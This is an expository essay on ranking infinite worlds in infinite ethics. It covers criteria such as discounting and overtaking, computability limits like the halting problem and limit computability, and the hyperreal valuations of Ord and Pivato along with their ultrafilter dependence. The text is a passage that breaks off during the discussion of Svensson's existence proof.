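# Computability limits on ranking infinite worlds in AI decision procedures

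## Infinite worlds, ranking criteria and computability

Infinite ethics studies how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people, days or generations. Economists came to the subject through the theory of saving, where a plan affects an endless series of later generations. Philosophers came to it mostly through cosmology, which leaves open, and on some readings favours, an infinite universe with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. Both groups have proposed rules for ranking such worlds. Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. It matters when a machine has to choose between infinite worlds, because a rule that ranks them in theory may be impossible for any program to follow.

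Adding up well-being can fail to rank infinite worlds. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) compares two endless lives, one with two units of well-being every day and the other with one. Most people would prefer the first life. But the running totals 2, 4, 6, … and 1, 2, 3, … both grow without bound, so both sums are infinite, and they are equal in the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities. Adding or subtracting a finite amount also leaves an infinite total unchanged, so ending a famine and causing one would rank equally. If the world also contains infinite misery, the net total is undefined.

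Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. A theory that tells an agent to do the most good needs one rule for adding up value and another for selecting an act based on the totals. If every act has the same total, the selection rule gives no reason to pick one over another. The agent doesn't have to be sure that the world is infinite, because any probability above zero is enough to give every available act the same infinite expected value. A machine that chooses between two prospects has the same problem. It has to return "the first", "the second" or "either will do" in finite time, so it needs a way to compare infinite worlds without using their totals.

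### Utility streams and the axioms

Economists write a world as a utility stream, an infinite sequence of numbers x = x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which xₙ is the welfare at position n. The positions can be days in one life, successive generations, or people. This notation assumes that the positions have a fixed order and that position n in one world corresponds to position n in the other. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) point out in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* that these assumptions often fail. Time puts generations in order, but the people within a generation have no natural order. When a choice affects who will be born, the people in one world have no natural counterparts in the other.

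Two common conditions on a ranking are weak Pareto and strong Pareto. Weak Pareto requires that a stream rank higher if it is better at every position, so 2, 2, 2, … ranks above 1, 1, 1, …. Strong Pareto requires that a stream rank higher if it is better at one or more positions and worse at none, so 2, 1, 1, 1, … ranks above 1, 1, 1, 1, …. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, regards strong Pareto as very demanding because the ranking has to reflect an improvement at a single position out of infinitely many.

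Finite anonymity is the usual formal version of impartiality. It requires that swapping the welfare of finitely many positions leave a stream equally good, so 5, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 5, 1, 1, … tie. A natural extension, which economists call strong anonymity, also covers reorderings that move infinitely many positions, but it contradicts strong Pareto. Asheim and colleagues illustrate this with the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros and so can be reordered into 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Strong anonymity makes the two streams equally good, but strong Pareto ranks the second above the first because it is better at position two and the same everywhere else. Most of the literature keeps strong Pareto and requires only finite anonymity.

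Completeness requires any two streams to be either ranked or equally good, and the whole ranking to be transitive. The Pareto conditions don't guarantee it. In another of Bostrom's pairs, 2, 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, …, each stream is better than the other somewhere, so neither Pareto condition applies. Finite anonymity doesn't help either, because no reshuffling of the second stream removes the 3. A ranking built from these axioms alone therefore leaves the pair unranked, which is different from calling the streams equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to one, however small, would put it ahead of the other, whereas unranked streams may stay unranked after a small improvement.

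A harder pair is

A = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

One of the impossibility arguments in Lauwers's survey relies on these two streams. A is better at every odd position and B at every even one, so neither dominates. Because they differ at every position, no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. Both follow simple patterns that are easy to continue, so the difficulty of comparing them doesn't come from not knowing what they contain.

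### Four ranking criteria

The table below states the four criteria that matter most, where Sₙ(x) is the running total x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Discounting is the standard method in economics. The other three formulas are essentially those in Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), except that Zame's overtaking rule is slightly stricter. The last column applies each criterion to two sequences from Bostrom, x = 3, 2, 3, 2, … and y = 4, 0, 4, 0, ….

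| Criterion | x ranks above y when | Result for 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 4, 0, 4, 0, … |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + … > y₁ + δy₂ + δ²y₃ + …, for one fixed δ between 0 and 1 | x is higher if δ > ½, y if δ < ½ |
| Long-run average | lim inf (Sₙ(x) − Sₙ(y)) / n > 0 | x is higher, by ½ per position |
| Overtaking | there is a T such that Sₙ(x) > Sₙ(y) for every n ≥ T | x is higher, with T = 4 |
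| Patient limit | there is a δ₀ < 1 such that the discounted sum of x is higher for every δ between δ₀ and 1 | x is higher, with δ₀ = ½ |

The discounted sum gives every bounded stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. It is complete and satisfies strong Pareto, but it is not impartial. The stream 1, 0, 0, … gets the value 1 and 0, 1, 0, … gets only δ, though the two differ by a single swap. The effect is large over long periods. Lauwers reproduces a calculation in which a dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years to be worth more than a dollar consumed now if the discount rate is 1.4 percent, and about $206 if the rate is 2.7 percent.

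In another of Lauwers's examples, every generation can cut a forest at a sustainable rate and enjoy 0.25 units of welfare, forever. Alternatively, n generations cut less and get 0.1 each, the next n cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and everyone afterwards gets zero. On a scale where a constant stream of 1s is worth 1, the second plan with the best choice of n has a discounted value of about 0.30, against 0.25 for the first, so discounting favours destroying the forest. Overtaking and the patient limit both favour the sustainable plan for any particular n, because its total welfare keeps growing after the other plan's total has stopped.

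The long-run average has the opposite weakness. (The lim inf, or lower limit, in its formula is the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to or approaching, however far along one goes.) Averaging over infinitely many positions reduces any finite benefit to zero. After n positions, the average of the stream 2, 1, 1, 1, … exceeds that of 1, 1, 1, 1, … by 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. So the criterion violates strong Pareto. It also violates weak Pareto if the benefits shrink fast enough, as when 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … is compared with a stream of zeros.

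Overtaking does better on both counts. A benefit at one position stays in the running total permanently, and swapping two positions doesn't change the total once both have been counted. However, overtaking is incomplete, because two running totals can keep trading the lead forever. Versions of the criterion also differ. Zame's requires the lead to stay above some fixed positive amount, which excludes a lead that shrinks towards zero. Lauwers's is more permissive and ranks x higher if, from some time on, its total is never behind and is strictly ahead infinitely often, even if the totals keep drawing level in between. These differences don't matter for most pairs, but they decide the result when the totals keep drawing level.

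The patient limit is an attempt to use discounting without committing to a rate. The formula as stated doesn't quite satisfy finite anonymity, although Zame lists it among the criteria that do. The sequence 1, 0, 0, … has a higher discounted sum than 0, 1, 0, … for every δ below 1, so it ranks higher, by a margin that vanishes as δ approaches 1. Requiring the margin to stay above some positive number fixes this.

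### What a machine can compute

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. The usual mathematical model is the Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, Alan Turing introduced these machines in research on the foundations of mathematics and used them to prove that no general method can solve some problems. A question is computable if some program gives the right answer in every case and stops.

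The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a short proof, roughly as follows. Programs are finite texts, so they can be numbered. Suppose some program H answered every halting question correctly. Then one could write a program G that takes a number, uses H to determine whether the program with that number halts on its own number as input, and loops forever if H answers yes but stops if H answers no. Now suppose G is given its own number. If G stops, H must have answered no, and if G loops, H must have answered yes. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

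Rice's theorem extends this limit well beyond halting. It covers every property of what a program computes, as opposed to how the program is written. No program can decide such a property unless all programs have it or none do. For example, there is no general way to tell whether a program will output zero for ever. The same encyclopedia entry proves the theorem by reduction to a form of the halting problem.

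The halting problem is asymmetric, though, because running a program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but can never confirm that it runs forever. Logicians classify undecidable questions by this kind of asymmetry, using the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets out the definitions. A first-level question of the form "there is a step at which such and such happens", where a machine can check each step, is called Σ₁. Its negation, "at every step it fails to happen", is called Π₁.

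Questions at the second level combine two quantifiers. A Σ₂ question has the form "is there a time after which something always holds?", for example whether there will be a day after which it never rains again. Someone who reads the weather reports for ever can never be certain of either answer, because rain could return after any dry year and could stop for good after any wet day. The standard example in computability theory is whether a program produces an output for only finitely many inputs. The overtaking criterion has the same form: there is a position T after which the running total of x is always higher. This holds for streams of whole numbers or fractions, whose totals a machine can compare exactly. The form sets only an upper limit on difficulty, and some Σ₂ questions are easy.

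To measure how much harder the second level is, logicians imagine a halting oracle, a device that cannot be built but would determine in a single step whether any given program halts. Suppose a program generates the weather. To find out whether it will rain after day T, one can write a second program that searches for a rainy day after T and stops when it finds one, then use the oracle to determine whether that program stops. Trying T = 1, 2, 3, … in turn will eventually confirm that the rain ends, if it does. If it doesn't, the search never finishes. So even with the oracle, one can confirm a yes answer to a Σ₂ question but not, in general, a no answer, just as one can confirm without the oracle that a program halts but not, in general, that it runs forever.

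Some uncomputable questions are still limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it gives no signal that it has settled. Whether a program halts is one such question. The procedure guesses "it runs for ever" and switches to "it stops" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but as long as it is "it runs for ever", nobody knows whether it is final. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. The limit computable questions are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle could decide. The rain question is not limit computable in general. The obvious procedure guesses "over" in dry spells and "not over" on wet days, so its guesses never settle if the rain keeps returning, and no other procedure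 works in all cases either.

Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises expected reward. They treat limit computability as a minimum requirement, arguing that an ideal of perfect agency without it would be useless as a guide to practical research. That seems right for research, where one can run the procedure longer and hope for a better approximation. Limit computability is less reassuring for an agent that has to act by a deadline and can't tell whether its current guess will change.

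A real number is computable if a program can return it to any requested precision. The discounted sum of a computable stream is computable when its welfare levels have known bounds, because late terms carry little weight. With welfare between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.9862, which corresponds to the 1.4 percent rate above, the first 332 terms determine the value to within one hundredth, again on the scale where a constant stream of 1s is worth 1. A program can compare two computable numbers by calculating both more and more precisely until it finds which is larger, but if they are equal, it will run forever. In Leike and Hutter's terms, "greater than" between computable quantities is a Σ₁ question. A criterion may therefore assign every world a computable value even though no program can always decide whether one world is better than another.

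### Two ways to give a world to a machine

None of this is fully defined until we specify what input the machine receives. An infinite stream doesn't fit into a finite memory, and Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, describe the two standard ways around this. The machine can read the stream term by term from an infinite tape, in which case it has seen only a finite beginning at any moment, and infinitely many other streams share that beginning. Or it can receive a finite program that generates the stream, which fixes every term from the outset.

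For A, the difference between reading the terms and being given a rule for them looks large. A machine that reads 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on from a tape can't rule out, even after a million terms, that all the rest are zeros. If it is instead given the instruction "write 1 at odd positions and 0 at even ones", it has a complete description of the sequence. A physical or economic theory that implies the welfare at each position would also work, since the machine could reason about the theory as well as calculate from it.

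Having the text of a program generally gives less advantage over running it than it seems to. Hoyrup and Rojas report a theorem, proved by Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and also by Ceitin, about programs that produce an output at every position. If a machine must always answer yes or no about whether the sequence has a property, the program's text is no more useful than the terms obtained by running it. Friedberg gave an example showing that the text can help when only "yes" answers need confirmation. Hoyrup and Rojas find that, in a wide range of cases, the only extra help the text provides is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

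These results apply to a machine that must handle every possible program. If every program it receives is instead a finite block of numbers with an instruction to repeat the block forever, the machine can compute the long-run average exactly by adding up the block and dividing by its length. A machine that reads the same streams from a tape can't do this, even if the streams are guaranteed to repeat, because it can never determine the block's length from the numbers it has read so far.

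### Three different obstacles

A machine can be unable to produce a ranking for reasons that are largely unrelated to each other, and saying "you can't compute it" doesn't distinguish between them.

A ranking of infinite worlds may have no explicit definition. Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exist. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain infinite selections exist without specifying how to make them. Zame proved that no such ranking can be explicitly described. The same is true of rankings that rest on a free ultrafilter, which consistently counts, for every set of positions, either that set or its complement as "large", and never counts a finite set as large. A programmer therefore has no definition to implement, and neither faster hardware nor a halting oracle would help, because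 nobody can write down the question to put to the oracle. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how exactly to order infinite streams.

A ranking may also have an explicit definition that no program can apply in general. The overtaking criterion, for example, takes one line to state, and a student can check it by hand on many examples. But it requires a condition to hold for every n ≥ T, which checking finitely many values of n cannot establish. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by how difficult they are. It matters whether a comparison is computable, limit computable or neither, because if it is limit computable, a program can still make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

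Finally, a ranking may be computable for some classes of worlds, such as those made of repeating blocks, and not for others. Whether this limitation is serious depends on which worlds the machine will encounter and whether it can determine that a given world belongs to a class for which the ranking is computable.

Parts of the same ranking can differ in whether they are explicitly definable and computable. For example, a complete ranking that a free ultrafilter generates from running totals has no explicit definition as a whole. But it agrees with overtaking wherever overtaking gives a strict ranking, so a large part of it is explicit, though not computable in general. Within that part, some pairs can be ranked with simple arithmetic, such as 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 1, 1, … when they are given as repeating blocks.

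## Valuing infinite worlds with hyperreal numbers

In ordinary arithmetic, the running totals 1, 2, 3, … and 2, 4, 6, … both have the limit +∞. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal quantities, so two worlds with these totals can have different infinite values. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) redefines infinite sums and integrals so that their results are hyperreal numbers, and argues that this removes a common motive for discounting the future. Ord had suggested the idea for utility streams to Bostrom in 2004, the mathematician Marcus Pivato worked it out independently in a 2008 paper, and Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* contains a version of it.

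### Building the numbers

Mathematicians build each hyperreal number from an infinite sequence of real numbers. The ordinary number 5 becomes 5, 5, 5, …, and arithmetic works term by term, so 1, 2, 3, … plus 5, 5, 5, … is 6, 7, 8, …. Deciding when two sequences represent the same number is harder. Requiring them to agree at every position is too strict. For example, the product of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 0, 0, 0, …, and in ordinary algebra a product is zero only if one of its factors is. One of these two sequences must therefore count as zero, and which one depends on whether the odd or the even positions are used to decide equality.

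A free ultrafilter settles this for every set of positions at once, by labelling some sets "large". The labels have to meet four conditions, which Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, states formally:

- No finite set is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For every set, either it or its complement is large.

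It follows that a set and its complement are never both large, since they share no positions, and that any set missing only finitely many positions is large. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its terms are greater on a large set. Any two hyperreals are comparable because the positions where the first sequence is greater than, equal to or less than the second form three sets, exactly one of which is large. Pivato's proof that free ultrafilters exist uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, and produces no example.

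Ord writes [1, 2, 3, …] for the hyperreal number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents, and calls this number ω. It is infinite because the terms of the sequence eventually exceed any given real number and stay above it. Its reciprocal, [1, ½, ⅓, …], is infinitesimal, which means greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The usual rules of algebra still apply, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is zero. These rules carry over by the transfer principle, under which every first-order statement (roughly, one about numbers and not about sets of numbers) that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals.

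### From streams to values

A utility stream is already a sequence of real numbers, so one might treat the stream itself as its hyperreal value. Bostrom explains why this fails. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … differ at only one position, so they would represent the same number, and an agent who could affect only finitely many positions could never change the value of the world. The remedy is to use the running totals:

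V(x) = [S₁(x), S₂(x), S₃(x), …]

Ord describes this as a sum that runs up to ω instead of up to a finite number. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which is the sequence that defines ω, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. The stream 2, 2, 2, … has running totals 2, 4, 6, …, which are double the terms of ω, so its value is 2ω. The stream 0, 1, 1, … has running totals 0, 1, 2, …, each one less than the corresponding term of ω, so its value is ω − 1. Losing one unit at one position makes this world worse by exactly one unit, although its total is still infinite.

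The table gives some further values, mostly from Ord. The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | ω² |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | 2^ω − 1 |
| 1 at square-numbered positions, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | ⌊√ω⌋ |
| ½, ¼, ⅛, … | ½, ¾, ⅞, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |

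Strong Pareto and finite anonymity hold for every choice of ultrafilter, for the same reasons as with overtaking. If x is nowhere worse than y and is better by c at position k, its running total exceeds y's by at least c from position k onwards. Those positions form a large set, so V(x) exceeds V(y) by at least c. A rearrangement that moves only positions up to N leaves the running totals from N onwards unchanged, so the value is also unchanged.

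Assigning hyperreal values to worlds also lets an agent calculate expected values. In one of Bostrom's examples, the first act is certain to produce 1, 3, 1, 1, …, which is worth ω + 2. The second act produces 1, 1, 1, …, which is worth ω, with probability p. Otherwise it produces 1, 4, 1, 1, …, which is worth ω + 3. The second act's expected value is ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better than the first exactly when p is less than ⅓.

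Gambles with infinitely many outcomes are harder to value because their hyperreal expected value can depend on the order of summation. In the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, each outcome adds 1 to the expected value. Adding them one coin toss at a time gives ω. Ord instead sums over the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, …, most of which have probability zero, and gets ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinitely smaller. A machine using hyperreal expectations would therefore need a fixed convention for the order of summation.

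### Where the ultrafilter decides

All ultrafilters give the same formula in these examples, but they don't for Ord's stream 1, −2, 3, −4, …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The total is (n + 1)/2 at an odd position n and −n/2 at an even one. The stream's value is ω/2 + ½ if the set of odd positions is large and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is large, so the same world is infinitely good under one ultrafilter and infinitely bad under another.

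The choice of ultrafilter matters much less for the pair A = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The totals of A are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and those of B are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …, so A is ahead by 1 at every odd position and tied with B at every even one. A is therefore better by one unit if the set of odd positions is large, and the two are equally good if the set of even positions is large. No ultrafilter puts B ahead, but only because the list starts at a position where A has the 1.

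In Bostrom's example, one world has value 0 everywhere and the other repeats the block 1, −2, 1, so the second world's running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. The positions fall into three classes according to their remainder on division by 3, and exactly one class is large. The second world is better if its running total is 1 on the large class, worse if it is −1, and equally good if it is 0. Bostrom suggests that a defender of hyperreals could call this indeterminacy a virtue, since intuitions about the pair are unclear too.

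Ord considers three ways to respond. The most modest is to leave a sum undefined whenever its value depends on the ultrafilter, or to call it +∞ if it is infinite and positive on every ultrafilter. But the value of A is ω/2 + ½ or ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter, so A would be worth just +∞. Adding seven units of welfare to A would then not change its value, and infinitarian paralysis would return for one of the simplest streams.

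The boldest response is to fix one ultrafilter, which gives every stream a definite value and makes the ranking complete. But nobody can specify which ultrafilter is in use, and Ord accepts that some of the values would be arbitrary and unknowable.

Ord takes an intermediate position and asserts only what holds on every ultrafilter. For S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, one can assert that S is infinite, that its absolute value is less than ω and that S − S = 0, but not that S is positive. A change to a stream usually has a definite size even when the stream's value doesn't. For example, adding 7 to one term of S raises the sum by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter. This difference is the information an agent needs when its choice affects only finitely many positions.

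Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them, in some sense, count the odd positions as large, S has an average value of ¼, the same value that Abel, Euler and Borel summation give. The same reasoning would put A ahead of B by ½. But "half of the ultrafilters" has no agreed meaning, and Ord leaves the idea as a suggestion.

### Equivalence with overtaking

Ord states that V(x) is greater than V(y) on every free ultrafilter exactly when x overtakes y, and the proof is short. Asserting only the comparisons that hold on every free ultrafilter therefore gives the familiar overtaking ranking.

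If x overtakes y, then x has the higher total at every position from some T onwards. The set of positions where x has the higher total therefore excludes only finitely many positions, so it belongs to every free ultrafilter, and V(x) > V(y) whichever one is used.

Suppose x does not overtake y. Then there are infinitely many positions where x's total is no higher than y's. Let E be the set of these positions, and label as large every set that contains all but finitely many members of E. These labels satisfy the first three conditions for an ultrafilter, and by the lemma that Pivato uses, any such labelling extends to a free ultrafilter. E is large on that ultrafilter, so V(x) is not greater than V(y). There is therefore at least one ultrafilter on which x is not ranked above y, which completes the proof.

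The other versions of overtaking also have hyperreal counterparts. Lauwers's more permissive rule, which ranks A above B, corresponds to counting x as better when it is at least as good on every ultrafilter and strictly better on some. Zame's stricter rule corresponds to requiring a lead that is more than infinitesimal on every ultrafilter.

Hyperreals add values and differences to the overtaking ranking, but they add no new rankings unless someone fixes an ultrafilter. Ord acknowledges this and recommends overtaking as the simpler tool for anyone who only wants an ordering. Overtaking can also compare gambles with finitely many outcomes, although Ord thinks that comparing uncertain prospects requires more than overtaking. The method is to average each gamble's streams, weighted by their probabilities, and apply overtaking to the averages. In Bostrom's example, the second act has the average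 stream 1, 1 + 3(1 − p), 1, 1, …, which overtakes 1, 3, 1, 1, … exactly when p is less than ⅓, as before.

Ord is sympathetic to the criticism that the hyperreal theory is just a study of growth rates under another name, but compares hyperreals to irrational numbers. A mathematician could avoid π by talking only about the areas of polygons with more and more sides and get the same results, but every formula that used π would become more cumbersome. This is a fair defence of the notation, but it doesn't help a machine with the comparisons, which are exactly as hard as those under overtaking.

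### What a machine could store

A program can handle many hyperreal values as formulas. For example, the stream 4, 10, 16, 22, … has running totals 4, 14, 30, 52, …, which follow the formula 3n² + n. Its value is therefore 3ω² + ω, which the program can store as the coefficients 3, 1, 0. To compare two values, the program subtracts the second list of coefficients from the first and looks at the first nonzero result. If that is positive, the first value is greater. This method doesn't need an ultrafilter, because a nonzero polynomial has the same sign from some n onwards. With fractions as coefficients, the program can also add values and multiply them by probabilities without rounding.

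Ord points out that lists of coefficients can't represent all the infinities smaller than ω, such as √ω, and a program would need more kinds of formulas for those. Oscillating totals are a worse problem. The values of A and B also have closed forms, ω/2 rounded up and ω/2 rounded down, but these are equal if ω is even and differ by 1 if it is odd, and algebra can't determine which it is.

A programmer could stipulate that ω is even or, more strongly, that for every whole number m, the multiples of m form a large set. The stronger stipulation is consistent, because any finite number of these sets share infinitely many positions, and it settles every comparison between streams made of repeating blocks. Under it, A and B tie, Bostrom's block 1, −2, 1 is worth zero, and 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is worth −ω/2. In Pivato's more general construction, one can choose the ultrafilter so that rearranging welfare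 within blocks of a fixed length never changes a stream's value. B is such a rearrangement of A, obtained by swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on.

These rules specify only part of an ultrafilter. If two running totals trade the lead after 10, 100, 1,000, … positions, each stream leads for longer and longer stretches, which include multiples of every whole number. The stipulation about multiples therefore does not determine which stream ranks higher. The programmer can add another rule, but other cases will remain undecided because a whole ultrafilter has no finite specification.

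Even with a complete definition of a free ultrafilter, a machine could not apply it. For any program P, let E be the set of positions n such that P has halted by step n. A machine can check whether n belongs to E by running P for n steps. E is empty if P never halts and contains all but finitely many positions if it does. Under any free ultrafilter, E is therefore large exactly when P halts, so a program that could always tell which sets are large would solve the halting problem.

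### A definable hyperreal field

Surprisingly, there is a definable version of the hyperreal numbers. In *A definable nonstandard model of the reals*, Kanovei and Shelah (2003) prove that a formula of set theory can single out one extension of the real numbers that has infinite and infinitesimal elements and satisfies the transfer principle. They use all the ultrafilters instead of choosing one. They arrange them in a line, repeating each many times so that the arrangement is definable, and combine them into a single construction. The proof still needs the axiom of choice. Kanovei and Shelah note that without it, nobody can prove that any such extension with an infinite whole number exists.

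The definable field doesn't remove the obstacle to Ord's theory, because Ord's sums need a particular infinite whole number as their upper limit. In the usual construction that number is [1, 2, 3, …]. The definable field contains infinitely many infinite whole numbers, and its definition doesn't single one out. A cleverer definition can't easily do so either. Kanovei and Shelah point out that any infinite whole number N defines a free ultrafilter. The even positions count as large if N is even, the multiples of 3 count as large if N is a multiple of 3, and so on for every set. Defining N would therefore define an ultrafilter. The standard axioms of set theory don't supply such a definition, although some stronger axioms do. *Tools, objects, and chimeras* (2012) also contrasts the definable field with an ultrafilter, which isn't definable.

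Even if an extra axiom provided a definable N, the argument from the halting problem would still apply, so the valuation would be explicit but not computable. Kanovei and Shelah also mention a more modest construction for the whole numbers, using an ultrafilter that only covers sets definable in arithmetic. This construction doesn't require the axiom of choice.

Definability doesn't make the choice of number system any less arbitrary either. *A Semi-Constructive Approach to the Hyperreal Line* (2022) asks why anyone should prefer Kanovei and Shelah's field to other candidates that are unique in a different sense. A similar doubt applies to Ord's reassurance that all the usual hyperreal systems have the same structure under the continuum hypothesis (an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets). Two systems with the same structure can still differ on whether [1, 2, 3, …] is even, and that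 is the difference that matters for ranking worlds.

### The choice of ω

Ord lists the choice of ω as an unsolved problem. A sum that runs up to ω covers every finite position, but so does a sum that runs up to ω/2, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal to serve as a natural stopping point. Ord suggests that someone may find a principled reason for preferring ω, or that another number system, such as the surreal numbers, may have a more natural candidate. Otherwise, one could choose ω arbitrarily, just as any platinum rod could have been used to define the metre.

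The comparison with the metre is only partly right. A new standard metre changes the recorded length of every object but never which of two objects is longer. Summing up to a different infinite whole number affects the ranking in the same way as changing the ultrafilter, because each such number defines an ultrafilter. The ranking stays the same if one stream overtakes the other, but it may change for A and B. The choice of ω and the choice of ultrafilter are therefore a single source of arbitrariness in the ranking, and asserting only what holds on every ultrafilter deals with both.

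### Order and origin

The value of a stream also depends on the order of its positions. Ord's example is the stream 1, 2, 3, …. Adding a neutral period at the start gives 0, 1, 2, 3, … and lowers the value by ω, although the only change is a delay. Ord replies that any theory satisfying even weak Pareto must rank the delayed stream lower, because subtracting one unit from every position of the original gives the same stream. The reply seems decisive as long as the theory uses only the stream of numbers.

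In a 2026 response, *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied finds Ord's approach convincing and argues that most of its apparent defects have one cause. Cardinal arithmetic treats two infinite collections as equal in size whenever their members can be paired off. An infinite rearrangement is such a pairing, so anyone who wants infinity plus one to be greater than infinity should expect rearrangements to matter. Schmied also reports an email in which Ord blames mathematical education for making the cardinal rules seem obvious. Ord thinks these rules describe a useful concept of infinity, but the wrong one for this purpose.

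A commenter on Schmied's post objects that a theory meant to avoid discounting gives an infinite difference where discounting would give a finite one. The commenter compares the worlds 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, …, whose running totals are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, … and −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0, …. If the set of even positions counts as large, both worlds are worth zero. But adding one neutral period to the start of each moves the non-zero totals to the even positions, and the first world becomes better by ω. Its only advantage is that its good periods come slightly earlier.

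This is a strong objection to fixing one ultrafilter. It has much less force against asserting only the rankings that hold under every ultrafilter, because then neither world ranks strictly above the other, with or without the extra zeros. More generally, adding the same initial period to two streams never changes which overtakes the other.

Space does not even have a natural first position. Bostrom draws a sphere around the agent making the decision, expands it in equal steps of volume, and uses the welfare inside it as the running total. Ord similarly expands a sphere or cube from a chosen origin. A world with the same density of welfare ρ everywhere is then worth ρω³, after dividing by the volume of the sphere or cube of radius 1. In either case the result can depend on the starting point. Bostrom describes a line of places with welfare …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Expanding from the place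 with −1 gives totals −1, −3, −5, … and a value of −2ω + 1. Expanding from the place with 1, two steps away, gives totals 1, 3, 5, … and a value of 2ω − 1. Agents at those two places would disagree about whether this world is better or worse than an empty one.

Ord concedes that physical space probably has no privileged origin and that the theory needs much more development before it can apply to a realistic universe. Schmied considers centring the sum on the observer, finds this unprincipled, and is unsure how much the problem matters in practice. The choice of origin matters little in many cases. If two worlds differ at only finitely many places, the difference is the same from every origin once the sphere contains those places. If welfare per unit of volume is bounded, moving the origin by a fixed distance affects only a thin shell at the edge of the sphere. The shell's volume grows as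 the square of the radius, while a steady difference in welfare density adds up in proportion to the cube, so the world with the higher density ranks higher from every origin. This argument does not apply to the line of places above, because its welfare levels grow without limit.

Combining space and time creates another problem for Ord. If a world has welfare ω at every time, summing over time suggests a value of ω². But ω² is also the value of the stream 1, 3, 5, …, which is worse at every time because its welfare at each time is finite. Ord tentatively proposes expanding a region through space and time together instead of summing over one and then the other. This would make the two worlds equally good, so Pareto would fail for comparisons made time by time.

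Pivato's version needs no order or origin and works for any infinite set of people, a case to which Ord could not see how to apply the hyperreal method. Instead of running totals, Pivato takes the total welfare of every finite group of people and uses an ultrafilter that labels collections of finite groups as large. The resulting values satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but more comparisons then depend on which ultrafilter is chosen. Suppose the only requirement on the ultrafilter is that, for any finite group, the collection of finite groups containing it counts as large. Then x is better than y on every ultrafilter only when x has the higher total in some finite group and in every larger finite group that contains it. Given the streams 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 4, 0, 4, 0, …, neither stream beats the other by this test, because adding enough people from odd positions to any group puts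 the second stream ahead, and adding enough from even positions puts the first ahead. Overtaking ranks the first stream higher, but only because it uses the order in which the people are listed.

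## Why no complete impartial ranking can be written down

Fixing an ultrafilter makes the overtaking ranking complete, but nobody can specify the ultrafilter. Another method might give a complete ranking that can be written down. Since the 1960s, economists have studied whether a complete ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Diamond obtained the first negative result in 1965, showing that no such ranking is continuous if welfare at each position can be any number from 0 to 1. Arbitrarily small changes in welfare must therefore sometimes make a stream's rank jump.

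### Svensson's existence proof

Svensson's 1980 existence proof drops the continuity requirement. The proof, which Zame sketches, begins with a partial ranking that places x above y if rearranging finitely many terms of x can make it at least as good as y in every position and better in at least one. For example, 1, 5, 2, 2, 2, … ranks above 4, 1, 2, 2, 2, …, because swapping its first two terms gives 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, …. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity but leaves many pairs unranked, including A = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

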